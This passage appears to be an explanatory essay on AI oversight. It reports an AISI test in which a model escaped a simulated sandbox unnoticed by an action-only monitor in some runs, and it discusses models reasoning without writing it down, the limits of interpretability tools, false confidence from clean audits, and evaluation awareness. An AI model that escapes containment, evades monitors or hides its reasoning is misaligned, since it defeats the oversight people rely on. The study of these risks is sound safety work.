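In another test, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The result concerns monitoring of actions alone, and a monitor that also read the model's reasoning might have caught more.

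The trend probably comes from general progress rather than a decision that developers could reverse. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that models that were better at predicting text after their first stage of training were also better at reasoning without writing it down. Later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, could increase their control over what they wrote. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but conclude that larger, more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

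This makes internal evidence more valuable, but the need for tools that provide it has grown faster than their reliability. A model that solves a problem without writing anything down still has to compute the steps, and the Jacobian lens has shown some of those steps in Claude, though not all. A monitor that reads text can follow an argument from sentence to sentence, whereas current tools for internals mostly return words or short descriptions that seldom show how one step led to another.

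### False confidence

That combination is dangerous because developers may come to rely on a tool before it is good enough. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks, and warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

In the earlier example of a search that finds a deception circuit only 30 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of one from 10 to about 7 per cent. Now suppose the developer believes that the search would succeed 90 per cent of the time, perhaps because it did so on planted faults. The developer will put the chance at

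$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.10}{0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.90} \approx 1\%,$$

and the real risk is more than six times as high. If the developer then spends less on monitoring, or gives the model more freedom, the search may have done more harm than good even though every individual finding was correct.

Good explanations can make this worse. AI Frontiers quotes Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who found that explaining things leads people to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions. A clear account of how a model refuses harmful requests may lead engineers to overlook exceptions in the same way. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a system that would let specialists in other fields question a model, receive an explanation in their own terms and order a correction, without knowing how AI works. That would address his complaint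 that research on internals rarely leads to action. But those users would struggle to notice a wrong explanation, so the system would have to be very reliable or indicate when its explanations are uncertain.

The decline in written reasoning and the risk of false confidence call for different responses only if a company uses internal evidence to reassure itself that a model is safe. A warning from a probe or a dictionary feature is a reason to investigate, and a false warning usually leads to nothing worse than wasted work. A clean result deserves little weight until someone has measured how often the method misses the problem it is meant to detect. On present evidence, developers have good reason to add checks that use internal tools, but very little reason to drop other checks because of what those tools show.

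Companies may find that hard to stick to, since finding no problems helps them release a product on time. This is one reason to let outsiders examine the models too. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from behavioural tests, and that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access to models, including their internals.
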